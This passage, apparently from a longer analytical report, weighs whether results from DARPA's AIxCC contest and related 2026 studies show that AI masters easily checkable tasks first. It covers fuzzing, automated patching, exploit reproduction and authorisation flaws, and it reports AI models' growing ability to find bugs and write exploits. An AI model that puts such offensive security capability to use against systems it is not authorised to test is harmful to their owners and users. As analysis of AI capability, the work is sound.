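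Wei's main example of search is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that he describes as a clever form of guess-and-check, used on problems such as finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven smaller ones. He notes that it may overfit to its one problem, which does no harm when that problem is all anyone cares about. Overfitting is also harmless for a PoV, which only has to crash one program when the organisers run it. A patch has to handle every input users send, including inputs absent from the check. Search with a crash check therefore suits finding bugs much better than repairing them.

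**AI masters tasks in order of how easy they are to check.** This is Karpathy's forecast, and the version of the claim that "first" refers to. In *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, a summary of a 2026 talk by Karpathy, Dubach writes that everything will be automatable eventually and that verifiability mainly determines the order. Testing this would require ranking a range of tasks by how easy they are to check, ranking them separately by when AI mastered them, and comparing the two lists. A few tasks out of order would not matter much, but a weak overall match would count against the forecast.

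Some tasks seem to have been mastered out of order. Language models wrote fluent prose years before they could reliably multiply long numbers, even though a computer can check a multiplication instantly and can't grade an essay that way. Karpathy can answer that models learned prose by imitating vast amounts of it, but that would mean the supply of examples can matter more than the ease of checking.

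The choices of AI companies matter too. In the talk that Dubach summarises, Karpathy said that users are "slightly at the mercy of whatever the labs are doing", and Dubach's example is the jump in chess ability between OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. On this account, the jump happened because OpenAI changed what it put into the training data, not because chess became easier to check. If companies prefer to train on checkable tasks, the order Karpathy expects could come from that preference as well as from any property of the tasks.

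### The idea in computer security

In 2026 several security researchers applied the search claim to their own field. Heelan (2026), in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, argues that an organisation can get more done simply by paying for more model use if an AI agent can search for solutions without human help and has an accurate, fast and automatic way to check them. He considers writing exploits the ideal case, because running an exploit shows whether it works. The security researcher Thomas Ptacek, whom Willison (2026) quotes, similarly says that an exploit either works or fails and that an agent "never gets bored".

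Heelan adds a condition that Wei and Karpathy leave out, which is that the search can be done offline and its result used later. Exploit writers can work this way, but an intruder inside someone else's network can't, because one wrong move may alert the defenders and permanently end the search. He compares intrusion with keeping a company's servers running, where an agent that deletes the main database can't simply try again. AIxCC fully met this condition because each system had its own copy of the software and could crash it any number of times.

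*Vulnerability Finding and PoCs*, by a researcher at Johannes Kepler University Linz (JKU), suggests that the best current uses of language models are those with "deterministic verifiers", meaning checks that always give the same verdict on the same input. It argues that unless the agents test their own findings, human reviewers have to spend time sorting through false reports.

These claims concern what search can do with an existing model. They do not show that security tasks were easier to train on, or that AI mastered them before less checkable work.

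### AIxCC's tasks on Wei's conditions

The table scores three of the contest's tasks from the position of a competing system, which had to decide during the round whether its own answer was good.

| Wei's condition | Finding a bug | Repairing a bug | Rejecting a false SARIF report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed answer | Yes, apart from disputes over harnesses | Partly, since a maintainer may want a different fix | Yes, but only the organisers had it |
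| Fast check | Seconds, after one build | Often minutes, with a new build for each candidate | None |
| Many checks at once | Yes | Yes, at a higher cost | None |
| Low noise | Yes for whether a bug exists | No | None |
| Graded reward | No | No | No |

When a project's own code crashes, people usually agree that something is wrong. The developers may not regard the crash as a vulnerability, though, as Apache POI's policy on exceptions showed. People agree less about repairs, because two patches can stop the same crash but change the code in different places or handle bad input differently.

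**Speed and scale.** A fuzzer needs one build for all its inputs, but each candidate patch changes the source code, so the system has to rebuild at least part of the program before it can replay PoVs and run tests. A full build of Wireshark takes minutes, far longer than the few seconds Wei describes. Zhang and colleagues note that Atlantis and Artiphishell saved the results of earlier builds to reduce recompilation after each change.

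The crash check is least noisy on memory errors. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that AddressSanitizer perfectly separates real bugs from imagined ones. They sent 112 bugs found by Claude Opus 4.6 to the makers of Firefox, and all were real. They still had another copy of Mythos Preview judge whether each bug in the model's reports was "real and interesting", because a real crash may affect almost nobody. The crash check therefore reliably shows that a bug exists, but not whether it matters. It can also miss a real bug, as it did for the systems that ran an input only once when the crash needed a second run.

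The check on patches is much noisier. Manual review found more than a third of the passing patches from Claude Code and MultiRetrieval to be wrong. By the formula above, more attempts would have found more passing patches, but a passing patch would have been no more likely to be correct.

All three tasks were pass or fail, since DARPA had dropped its graded score for patches before the semifinal. Wei suggests getting a graded reward by averaging pass-or-fail results over many examples. This helps someone training a model, but not a system searching for one particular input, which needs to know whether it is getting closer.

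Fuzzers get around this by treating newly reached code as a substitute reward. Some finalists tried to improve the substitute. Artiphishell had language models add notes to the code that showed the fuzzer other signs of progress. Atlantis steered its fuzzer by how close an input came to a suspicious place, while BugBuster had its fuzzer track only the paths that led to such places. There is little evidence that this targeting helped much. In delta scans, where systems knew which code to target, Zhang and colleagues found no planted bug that only these two systems had discovered.

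Carlini and colleagues have since used a five-tier scale for crashes themselves, from an ordinary crash to complete control over what the program does next. They ran their models once on each of about 7,000 entry points to open-source projects. Opus 4.6 reached the third tier once and never went higher, while Mythos Preview reached the top tier on ten targets. A count of crashes would have shown a large improvement, but not that the crashes differed in kind. AIxCC awarded the same 2 points for crashes at either end of such a scale.

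**False reports.** Rejecting a false SARIF report comes out worst, because no run of the program can confirm that a bug is absent.

The score is different for training. The organisers could instantly mark a verdict by comparing it with their label. Anyone with thousands of reliably labelled reports could therefore train a model on a task that meets Wei's first four conditions, even though the trained model could not check its own verdict on a new report. Kim's distinction applies here, because how checkable a task is depends on who checks it and when.

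### Checks that served search

In the final, teams used the crash and patch checks to guide their systems' search, and hardly any used them to train a model. The systems wrote a candidate, tested it, and tried again. Trail of Bits reported, from interviews held before the results, that FuzzingBrain ran thousands of agents in parallel because each one was unreliable. Atlantis gave a bug to several patching agents and stopped when one of them produced a patch that passed. BugBuster tried 16 combinations of how much randomness the model used and what information it received.

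Five of the seven systems also returned failed patches to the model and prompted it to work out what had gone wrong. This can improve the next attempt, but it doesn't change the model. Confirming crashes doesn't change the model either when a system calls a commercial one through an interface.

The teams did nearly all their work with commercial models. About 94 per cent of their spending on models went to Anthropic and OpenAI, and the rest to Google and xAI. Zhang and colleagues report that two teams fine-tuned open models, which means training them further for a particular job, but only Team Atlanta used its tuned model in the final. That model was a version of Meta's Llama, trained to pick out the code that the team's patching agents needed to see. The other teams had little reason to do the same, because tuning was expensive, suitable data was hard to get, and writing better instructions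 for a strong commercial model was safer.

Training may still have mattered earlier, when the AI companies built the models. Many programming tasks can be checked automatically, and a model trained on them might become better at finding bugs without practising that task. Carlini and colleagues say that they did not explicitly train Mythos Preview for its security abilities, which they attribute to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. This counts against the idea that a model must practise a checkable task to master it. Practice on one checkable task might still improve performance on similar ones, but this looser claim is harder to test because almost any new ability in programming or security would fit it.

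### What DARPA said it was testing

DARPA's hypothesis for AIxCC seems to have been that AI systems could both identify and patch vulnerabilities in the kind of code that critical infrastructure relies on. DARPA never described the competition as a test of the verifiability thesis. Its announcement at the end of the semifinal in August 2024 does not state the hypothesis, but it quotes Carney, the programme manager, saying that at the launch "we didn’t know if our hypothesis would be proven" and then that AI systems had now shown they could do both. As evidence he cited discoveries in all five projects and successful patches in four.

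In the semifinal guide, DARPA wrote that one goal was to find out what was possible with its partner companies' general-purpose models, and called this a "research question". That is why it banned custom-trained models from the semifinal. The ban also made the semifinal fairer by giving every team the same models, but it meant the round could not show whether the contest's checks were good for training. The final allowed custom models with approval, and produced only one example, Team Atlanta's.

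Carney's hypothesis is about whether AI can do a particular job. It could be right even if the verifiability thesis were wrong and checkable tasks had no advantage over others. To test the thesis, DARPA would have needed to compare tasks that differed in how easy they were to check but were otherwise alike. None of its four stated scoring objectives called for such a comparison.

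## Whether the results support the claim or presuppose it

The finalists found 54 of the 63 planted bugs, and a program could confirm each find. That fits the verifiability thesis, but the thesis compares tasks that are easy to check with tasks that are not, and the final contained almost none of the second kind.

### A contest with one kind of task

About 97 per cent of the points the seven systems earned came from work that the organisers checked by running code. The rest came from verdicts on the 13 SARIF reports. With so little other work for comparison, the results can't show how much ease of checking contributed to the systems' success.

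The final's result of 54 out of 63 could be the same whether the thesis is right or wrong, because every planted bug could crash its program. If AI systems found 86 per cent of such bugs but only 20 per cent of those that don't cause a crash, such as an authorisation error that lets one patient open another's file, the thesis would look right. If they found 86 per cent of both kinds, it would look wrong.

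The rules counted only crashes, so a system that noticed an authorisation error would have earned nothing for it.

Later work on bug finding has a similar gap. Carlini and colleagues give four reasons, roughly in order of priority, why their account of Claude Mythos Preview deals mainly with memory errors. First, critical software is mostly written in languages that allow such errors. Second, auditors have already removed the easy ones, so those that remain are a good test. Third, memory errors are particularly easy to verify, and fourth, the team has long experience with them. These reasons are sensible, but some of the most striking results of 2026 therefore also come from the type of bug with the best check.

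None of this makes AIxCC circular. DARPA assumed that it could score only tasks a machine could mark, but it did not assume that AI would do well on them. Because the competition included only such tasks, it did not test whether AI does better on them than on others. Using the 86 per cent as evidence for that claim would require a figure for other tasks from another source.

### How far success should move a belief

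Some invented numbers show how weak the support is. Suppose someone thinks the thesis is 50 per cent likely to be true. The alternative is that AI is getting better at most things, whether or not they are easy to check. If the thesis is true, the chance that the finalists find most of the planted bugs is 0.9. If general progress is the whole story, it is 0.75. After the success, the belief in the thesis should be

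(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.75) = 0.545,

or about 55 per cent.

Suppose a different contest had paired each checkable task with an uncheckable one of similar difficulty, and "success" meant doing clearly better on the checkable tasks. The probability of success might be 0.7 under the thesis and only 0.2 under general progress.

| Contest | Chance of success if the thesis is true | Chance if only general progress is at work | Belief after success | Belief after failure |
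|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable tasks only | 0.9 | 0.75 | 55% | 29% |
| Matched tasks | 0.7 | 0.2 | 78% | 27% |

How strongly a success supports the claim depends on the ratio between its chance if the claim is true and its chance if the claim is false. That ratio is 1.2 for the first contest and 3.5 for the second. Matching one success in the second contest would take seven independent successes in contests like the first, and contests that use the same crash check would not be independent.

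The 0.75 chance of success from general progress alone matters most. Someone who put that chance at 0.3 would move from 50 to 75 per cent confidence in the thesis. But after the contest, an ordinary fuzzer, an older kind of tool with no language model, found more than half of the planted bugs. That makes it hard to argue that the finalists would probably have failed if the thesis were false.

### The case for counting the success

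The best argument for treating AIxCC as evidence is that it could have gone badly. In 2023 nobody had shown that autonomous systems could find and repair bugs in large real projects at this scale. The semifinalists found 37 per cent of the planted bugs and patched 25 per cent. When DARPA announced the winner, its director called the programme "high-risk and high-reward", and Carney said people in the community had gone from AI sceptics to advocates. The semifinal figures support their account, though both had an interest in presenting the result as a surprise.

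Failure in the competition would have counted against the thesis. Seven well-funded teams had strong models, a nearly noiseless crash check, and as many attempts as their budgets allowed. If they had found only five bugs, it would have been hard to maintain that AI does well wherever checking is easy. In the table, failure lowers belief in the thesis from 50 to 29 per cent, a larger change than the increase from success. Because the thesis could have failed this test and didn't, the results give it some support.

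If AI masters checkable tasks first, it should do well on a set of checkable tasks, but general progress would also predict this. The result therefore supports the thesis only to the extent that it was less likely under competing explanations. The uncertainty of 2023 does not change this, because it applied to both explanations. Someone who gave the teams a 0.36 chance of success under the thesis and 0.30 under general progress would have been surprised by the result, but the likelihood ratio is still 1.2, which raises belief in the thesis only from 50 to 55 per cent.

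A failure might not have fully counted against the thesis either. Zhang and colleagues could not tell whether a low score reflected weak technique, an outage or a strategic choice. Supporters of the thesis could have blamed the engineering, correctly for some teams.

### Other explanations that fit

Carlini and colleagues attribute Mythos Preview's security skills to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. This is the general-progress explanation in the table, and there are at least two other explanations.

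Finding bugs is easy to divide up as well as easy to check. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts much stronger AI performance on software engineering tasks that are easy and cheap to verify and need little new thinking. A reply on the Alignment Forum suggests that AI does well on these tasks partly because they are easy to split and delegate, not only because developers can train on them, and that this is the main reason for the longest tasks. Carlini and colleagues had a model rank each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain interesting bugs, then sent a separate agent to each file, starting with the most promising. The agents did not need to know what the others were doing. Some tasks that are easy to check can't be divided this way, and they would make a good test of which property matters.

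The other explanation reverses cause and effect. A task may look uncheckable because models are still bad at it. The evidence comes from *three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, which gave 12 models three attempts each at reproducing a published AI safety experiment. Almost every attempt failed until GPT-5, so on a pass-or-fail measure the ability seemed to appear suddenly. But the number of requirements the attempts met, out of 14, had been rising since GPT-3.5. The attempts from 2023 were so far from correct that an automatic check could not have told them apart. The experiment covers only one task, and one person wrote the requirements, so it shows only that such a reversal can happen. The reversal does not apply to crashes, since a sanitizer gives a sound verdict on even the worst input. It does affect the other half of the comparison, because some tasks that people now call uncheckable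 may look different in two years.

A survey of tasks could also find that AI does best on those it can check even if the checking had no effect on the solving, because a model that knows a subject well is better at both solving its problems and spotting wrong answers. *When Does Verification Pay Off* (2025) had language models solve problems and judge proposed solutions, and found that the two kinds of accuracy correlate strongly across types of task. Maths problems and sudoku were easier to judge than the models' success at solving them would suggest, but on questions of factual recall, checking an answer took essentially the same knowledge as giving it.

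### Contrasts inside the final

The final did include some differences that bear on the thesis, though the organisers did not design them as comparisons.

The finalists missed nine of the 63 planted bugs, even though each had a working PoV and the same kind of check as the rest. This rules out only the strongest reading of the thesis, that easy checking is enough. The sample is small, and the bugs were missed for different reasons. A plain fuzzer found two of the nine, so the finalists missed at least those two for reasons other than difficulty. The hidden timeouts in PDFBox were harder to check than an ordinary memory error because their traces look alike. Verifier's law doesn't predict when AI will solve a checkable task, so the nine bugs hardly count against it. They are more informative about the search claim, because repeated attempts at the encryption in curl kept failing for the same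 reason.

The 34 bugs that the fuzzer found are good evidence for the search claim, since fuzzing is little more than making a huge number of guesses and checking each one for a crash, but they are poor evidence about AI. Security engineers had known for years that searching with a crash check works, and the final confirmed it on new examples. The other 29 bugs are better evidence about language models, and the finalists found 22 of them. Zhang and colleagues report that six of the seven systems each solved between 7 and 16 bugs that the fuzzer had missed. The check was the same for all 63 bugs, but many of the 22 were distinctive because they came with a short code change to read or needed an input with a meaningful structure, so the models' advantage there came from reading and reasoning.

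The main confounder is that the organisers deliberately made several of the C challenges easy to fuzz, so another selection of bugs could have given the fuzzer a much smaller share. Zhang and colleagues also estimate that a system that reliably ran this fuzzer and one of their two basic patching agents would have finished in the top three. If so, good engineering and fairly ordinary methods would explain much of the scoreboard.

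When two agents repaired the same 63 bugs, reviewers rejected 46 of the 110 patches that had passed every automatic check. This is the clearest of the four contrasts because the model and the bugs are the same and only the strictness of the check differs. It bears on Wei's condition that the check should closely follow real quality, and on how to test Karpathy's forecast about the order in which AI masters tasks. The agents had nearly mastered repair in this experiment by the automatic checks, but were about halfway there by the reviewers' standard. Using automatic checks to date mastery will therefore tend to give too early a date where the checks are loose, and no date where there are no checks.

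Other researchers have found the same gap. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) notes that the benchmarks SEC-bench, ARVO and ExtractFix accept a patch if one exploit input no longer triggers a sanitizer report, and that such checks overestimate correctness. Outside security, the *Research Update* (2025) from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, examined 18 real tasks from two large open-source repositories. It found that agents often wrote code that worked but that nobody could use as it stood, because of poor tests, formatting or general quality. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compared the automatic grader of SWE-bench, a popular coding benchmark, with the judgement of maintainers, and found that maintainers would not merge many of the pull requests that passed.

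METR warns against reading this as a fixed limit on what the agents can do, because they might do better with more human feedback. The same caution applies to the 46 rejected repairs. The agents never had the stricter check while they worked, so the experiment shows how many errors a loose check misses, but not how many the agents would have corrected with the stricter one.

Atlantis, Buttercup and FuzzingBrain, which relied mainly on matching PoVs, made 14 correct judgments out of a possible 24 on valid SARIF reports. They made none out of a possible 15 on invalid reports, because they never answered "incorrect". We would expect this if the search claim is true, since running code can confirm a valid report but not an invalid one. But the teams chose not to answer, partly because a wrong verdict lowered their accuracy, so the zero reflects strategy as well as ability. BugBuster and Artiphishell,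 which mainly let a language model decide, did better. BugBuster judged ten reports correctly, and only eight were valid, so it correctly rejected at least two. Lacrosse also relied on a language model, but it crashed early and scored nothing.

With only five invalid reports and eight valid ones, a gap of less than about 55 percentage points for any one system could be due to chance.

### A study that could separate the explanations

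A better study would keep the bugs and models the same and change only what the agents can check while they work. One group would get a harness with a sanitizer, as in AIxCC. Another would get a degraded check, such as the same harness without the sanitizer, so that the invented parser would read its stray byte and continue without reporting an error. A third would get only the source code and submit an input without testing it. The researchers would grade all three groups with the full check, which the agents would not see.

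Zhang and colleagues list the lack of such controlled comparisons as a limitation of their analysis. They write that the most accurate approach would be to move the teams' techniques to one platform and measure each one's contribution with the same resources, but that this was too expensive for their paper.

The study would also need bugs that cause no crash, and authorisation errors are the obvious choice. A purpose-built monitor could report whenever a user receives someone else's record, while the degraded version might report only that the server answered the request. The researchers would have to match the crashing and non-crashing bugs for difficulty, perhaps by how long experienced testers take to find them.

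The main explanations would then predict different results:

| Explanation | Crash bugs without a check | Authorisation bugs with a check |
|---|---|---|
| Search: a check helps because a system can keep trying | Success falls sharply | Success rises towards the rate for crash bugs |
| Training: models have practised on checkable tasks | Success stays well above the rate for authorisation bugs | Success stays low until someone trains models on such bugs |
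| General progress: checking matters little | Success falls slightly | Success rises slightly |

One weakness of the training row is that models might also do well on crash bugs because the internet has many written examples of them. To separate the effects of practice and imitation, a developer would have to train copies of the same model, one rewarded by the check and one given the same number of solved examples to imitate, and do this for both kinds of bug. Few organisations could afford to do this with a strong model.

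With 60 bugs in each of two separate groups, a difference of less than about 18 percentage points could be due to chance. Giving every agent the same 60 bugs under each condition would lower that threshold, as would repeated attempts.

A harder problem is that the two checks reveal different amounts about the bug. AddressSanitizer is the same for every C program and contains no information about the particular bug. A monitor for an authorisation error has to encode the rule that the program breaks, for instance that a reader may create access tokens only for their own account. Working out that rule is often most of the work of finding the bug, so an agent that can read the monitor already has much of the answer. The monitor would have to stay hidden from the agent and report only whether the rule had been broken.

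### Experiments that change the check

In *SWE-Test*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment closest to the first half of this study. They fuzzed real C and C++ programs and recorded inputs that reached a branch (one outcome of a decision in the code) for the first time. The agent then had to produce an input that reaches the same branch, without seeing the recorded one. The recorded input proves that the task is possible. The researchers used 60 tasks from 16 programs and gave each agent up to 24 hours per task.

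In the open-loop version, the agent received the source code and the target but no information about how its inputs behaved. In the other version, it could also submit an input to a verifier that reported how close it had come. The score was 2 for reaching the target branch, 1 for reaching the function that contains it, and a fraction for partial progress. Seven models from four Chinese developers, all running in Claude Code, attempted all 60 tasks both ways.

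| Model | Solved with feedback, of 60 | Solved without feedback, of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 33 | 30 |
| GLM-5.2 | 25 | 16 |
| Kimi-K3 | 21 | 15 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 21 | 5 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 21 | 5 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 18 | 9 |
| GLM-5.1 | 14 | 1 |
| All seven | 36.4% | 19.3% |

Feedback improved every model's result and nearly doubled the average. Agents reached the right function in 75.2 per cent of attempts with feedback and 62.6 per cent without it. Of the attempts that reached the function, 48.4 per cent went on to reach the branch with feedback, compared with 30.8 per cent without it. These results directly support the search claim because they compare the same models on the same tasks with and without the check.

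The gain from feedback was uneven. The three models that did best without feedback solved 61 tasks without it and 79 with it, while the other four went from 20 to 74. Qwen3.8-Max, the strongest, gained only three tasks, which could easily be chance because each model had one attempt per task. If the pattern holds, a runnable check matters most to models that can't yet work out the answer by reading the code. Models would then succeed at checkable tasks first partly because the check compensates for weaker reasoning, and the lead of those tasks would shrink as models improved. Results from a single strong model are weak evidence for that.

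Higher reasoning effort also made up for some of the missing feedback. Without feedback, GLM-5.1 solved 2 tasks at medium effort and 11 at high effort. In Claude Code, five of the models averaged 33.0 per cent with feedback and 12.0 per cent without it. In Terminus 2, a different agent program, the same five averaged 7.2 per cent with feedback. The choice of agent program therefore changed the results at least as much as feedback did, although some of the Terminus 2 runs produced no valid score.

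Shi and colleagues describe the task as a proxy, since reaching a branch is not the same as finding a bug there. Their verifier also reports partial progress, which Wei lists as a separate condition of verifiability, whereas a PoV either crashes the program or doesn't. The experiment therefore measures how much a graded check helps search, not whether checkable tasks are easier to train on.

Two other studies changed the check in systems that reproduce known vulnerabilities from their public descriptions. *A Dual-Loop Agent Framework for Automated Vulnerability Reproduction* (2026) replaced a language model that judged whether an exploit had worked with a keyword search of the output. The success rate fell from 82.9 to 75.2 per cent and the system used 1.7 times as many tokens, because the keyword search often misclassified successes as failures and failures as successes. The keyword search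 is a degraded check in the sense of the study above, and the loss was moderate.

The drop was much larger in *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (2025), which removed all the feedback loops from its system, CVE-GENIE. The system then reproduced 5 of 15 vulnerabilities, a fall of 67 per cent, so the complete system must have reproduced all 15. Because the complete system never failed on this test set, removing a component could only lower the score, and the test probably exaggerates the effect. Removing the feedback loops also removed the chance to try again, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. Other changes had large effects too. CVE-GENIE succeeded on 9 of 15 without the component that gathers background information, and on none with a single agent in place of several specialised ones.

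Moutesidis (2026), in *The Model Proposes, the Code Disposes*, tested a different use of checking, to decide what to report. An agent attacked deliberately vulnerable practice targets, and a second model reviewed its findings before they were reported, with ordinary code enforcing the verdicts. Moutesidis registered the plan before the main experiment of 20 runs. The median share of reported findings that were real was 0.471 with review and 0.353 without it. The share of known flaws that the agent found did not differ significantly, though the experiment was too small to show that it was the same. In a further 40 runs, the reviewing model did all of the filtering, and the fixed rules alone removed no false reports.

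Checking made the reports cleaner but did not clearly lead to more discoveries. The checker was a model giving an opinion, so the result is weak evidence about a check that runs code.

Memory errors are the standard example of a checkable bug, but a security review of Intel TDX shows that checking them depends on having a harness and a sanitizer. TDX is a processor feature that isolates virtual machines from the computer that hosts them. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026) reports that the reviewers had Google's Gemini look for memory corruption and logic bugs in the C source code. They did not rely on the model to produce a working input for each suspected bug, and the main bottleneck was sorting and verifying the reports. Gemini sometimes overlooked a bounds check directly before the access it had flagged. The reviewers therefore asked for bugs several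 times, then had the model check each report several times in fresh conversations, since it tended not to reverse its judgment within one.

### Bugs that do not crash

The best source for the second half of the study is the benchmark in *Discovery or Memorization* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which contains 132 real flaws in application logic published between January 2025 and March 2026. In one, from the log-management program Graylog, a user who is allowed to create access tokens only for their own account can create one for the administrator by naming the administrator as its owner. The server's reply looks exactly like the reply to a legitimate request, and no sanitizer would detect the flaw.

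The researchers built a separate check for each flaw. They specified who must not be able to do what, then added hidden instrumentation that records the forbidden effect, such as a change in stored data or private content in a reply. Each check had to fire when they replayed a known exploit on the vulnerable version and not fire on the repaired one. They also renamed the software and removed other clues so that an agent could not rely on remembering a published report. They reviewed the records of all the runs and found no false verdicts.

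Six systems each had one attempt at every flaw with only the running application, and another with the source code as well. The limits were 20 minutes and $5. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, succeeding on 23 per cent. No system succeeded on 69 of the 132 flaws. Source code raised the average success rate from 11 to 18 per cent.

These rates are far below those for crashes. The earlier Claude Opus 4.6 found 47 of 51 vulnerabilities from the AIxCC final in the OpenSSF run. This difference can't be attributed to checkability, because too much else differed. Opus 4.6 had three attempts at each bug, at about $10 each, and the software's name was not hidden. When Yang and colleagues restored the names for 20 of their flaws, the success rate rose from 21 to 41 per cent. Their benchmark also gave no credit for finding a real flaw other than the one each task was about.

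More time and money helped little. On ten of the unsolved flaws, the researchers added stronger models and allowed an hour and $50 per attempt. Eight of 160 attempts succeeded, and five of those eight finished within the original limits. One of the added models, GPT-6 Astra, was not tested because the provider's safeguards blocked it.

The reasons for failure are more informative than the rates. Yang and colleagues sorted all 1,353 failed attempts from the main experiment:

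| Main reason for failure | Share |
|---|---|
| Did not work out which rule the program should enforce | 35% |
| Could not carry a test through, for example by looping or losing a login | 24% |
| Pursued the wrong target or misunderstood the interface | 22% |
| Misjudged its own result | 14% |
| Had the decisive evidence and did not use it | 5% |

A runnable check would help most directly with the fourth group, which accounts for only about one failure in seven. In one such case, MiniMax M2.5 took a server's success code as proof that it had got in, although the pages displayed "unauthorized". Feedback on partial progress might also rescue some of the agents that went in circles or in the wrong direction. A check would do less for the largest group, where the agents did not know what would count as a violation. On this evidence, logic flaws are harder mainly because the agent has to discover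 the rule, which is also why there is no off-the-shelf check. The two properties would be very hard to separate, even in a well-matched study.

Studies in which models only read code, with nothing to run for either kind of bug, point the same way. *VULPO* (2025), which trains models to detect vulnerabilities in source code, reports that every model it evaluated did poorly on improper access control. It attributes this to the flaw usually being a missing check, whereas memory corruption involves an explicitly unsafe operation that a reader can point to. *Distilling Lightweight Language Models for C/C++ Vulnerabilities* (2025) also found that all its models were strong on memory errors and that further training considerably improved two of them on permissions and access control. So part of the difference exists before anyone runs a test, but training can reduce it. This fits verifier's law,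 because the models may have learned about memory errors from tasks that a machine could mark, but the simpler explanation that they had read more about memory errors fits equally well.

In principle, an organiser could add the missing checks for authorisation errors to a future contest, but would have to write and review a new one for every bug. *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (2026) paired each of its vulnerabilities with an exploit program and a functional test. A language model drafted these programs, and the researchers reviewed each one by hand and ran it on the unpatched application.
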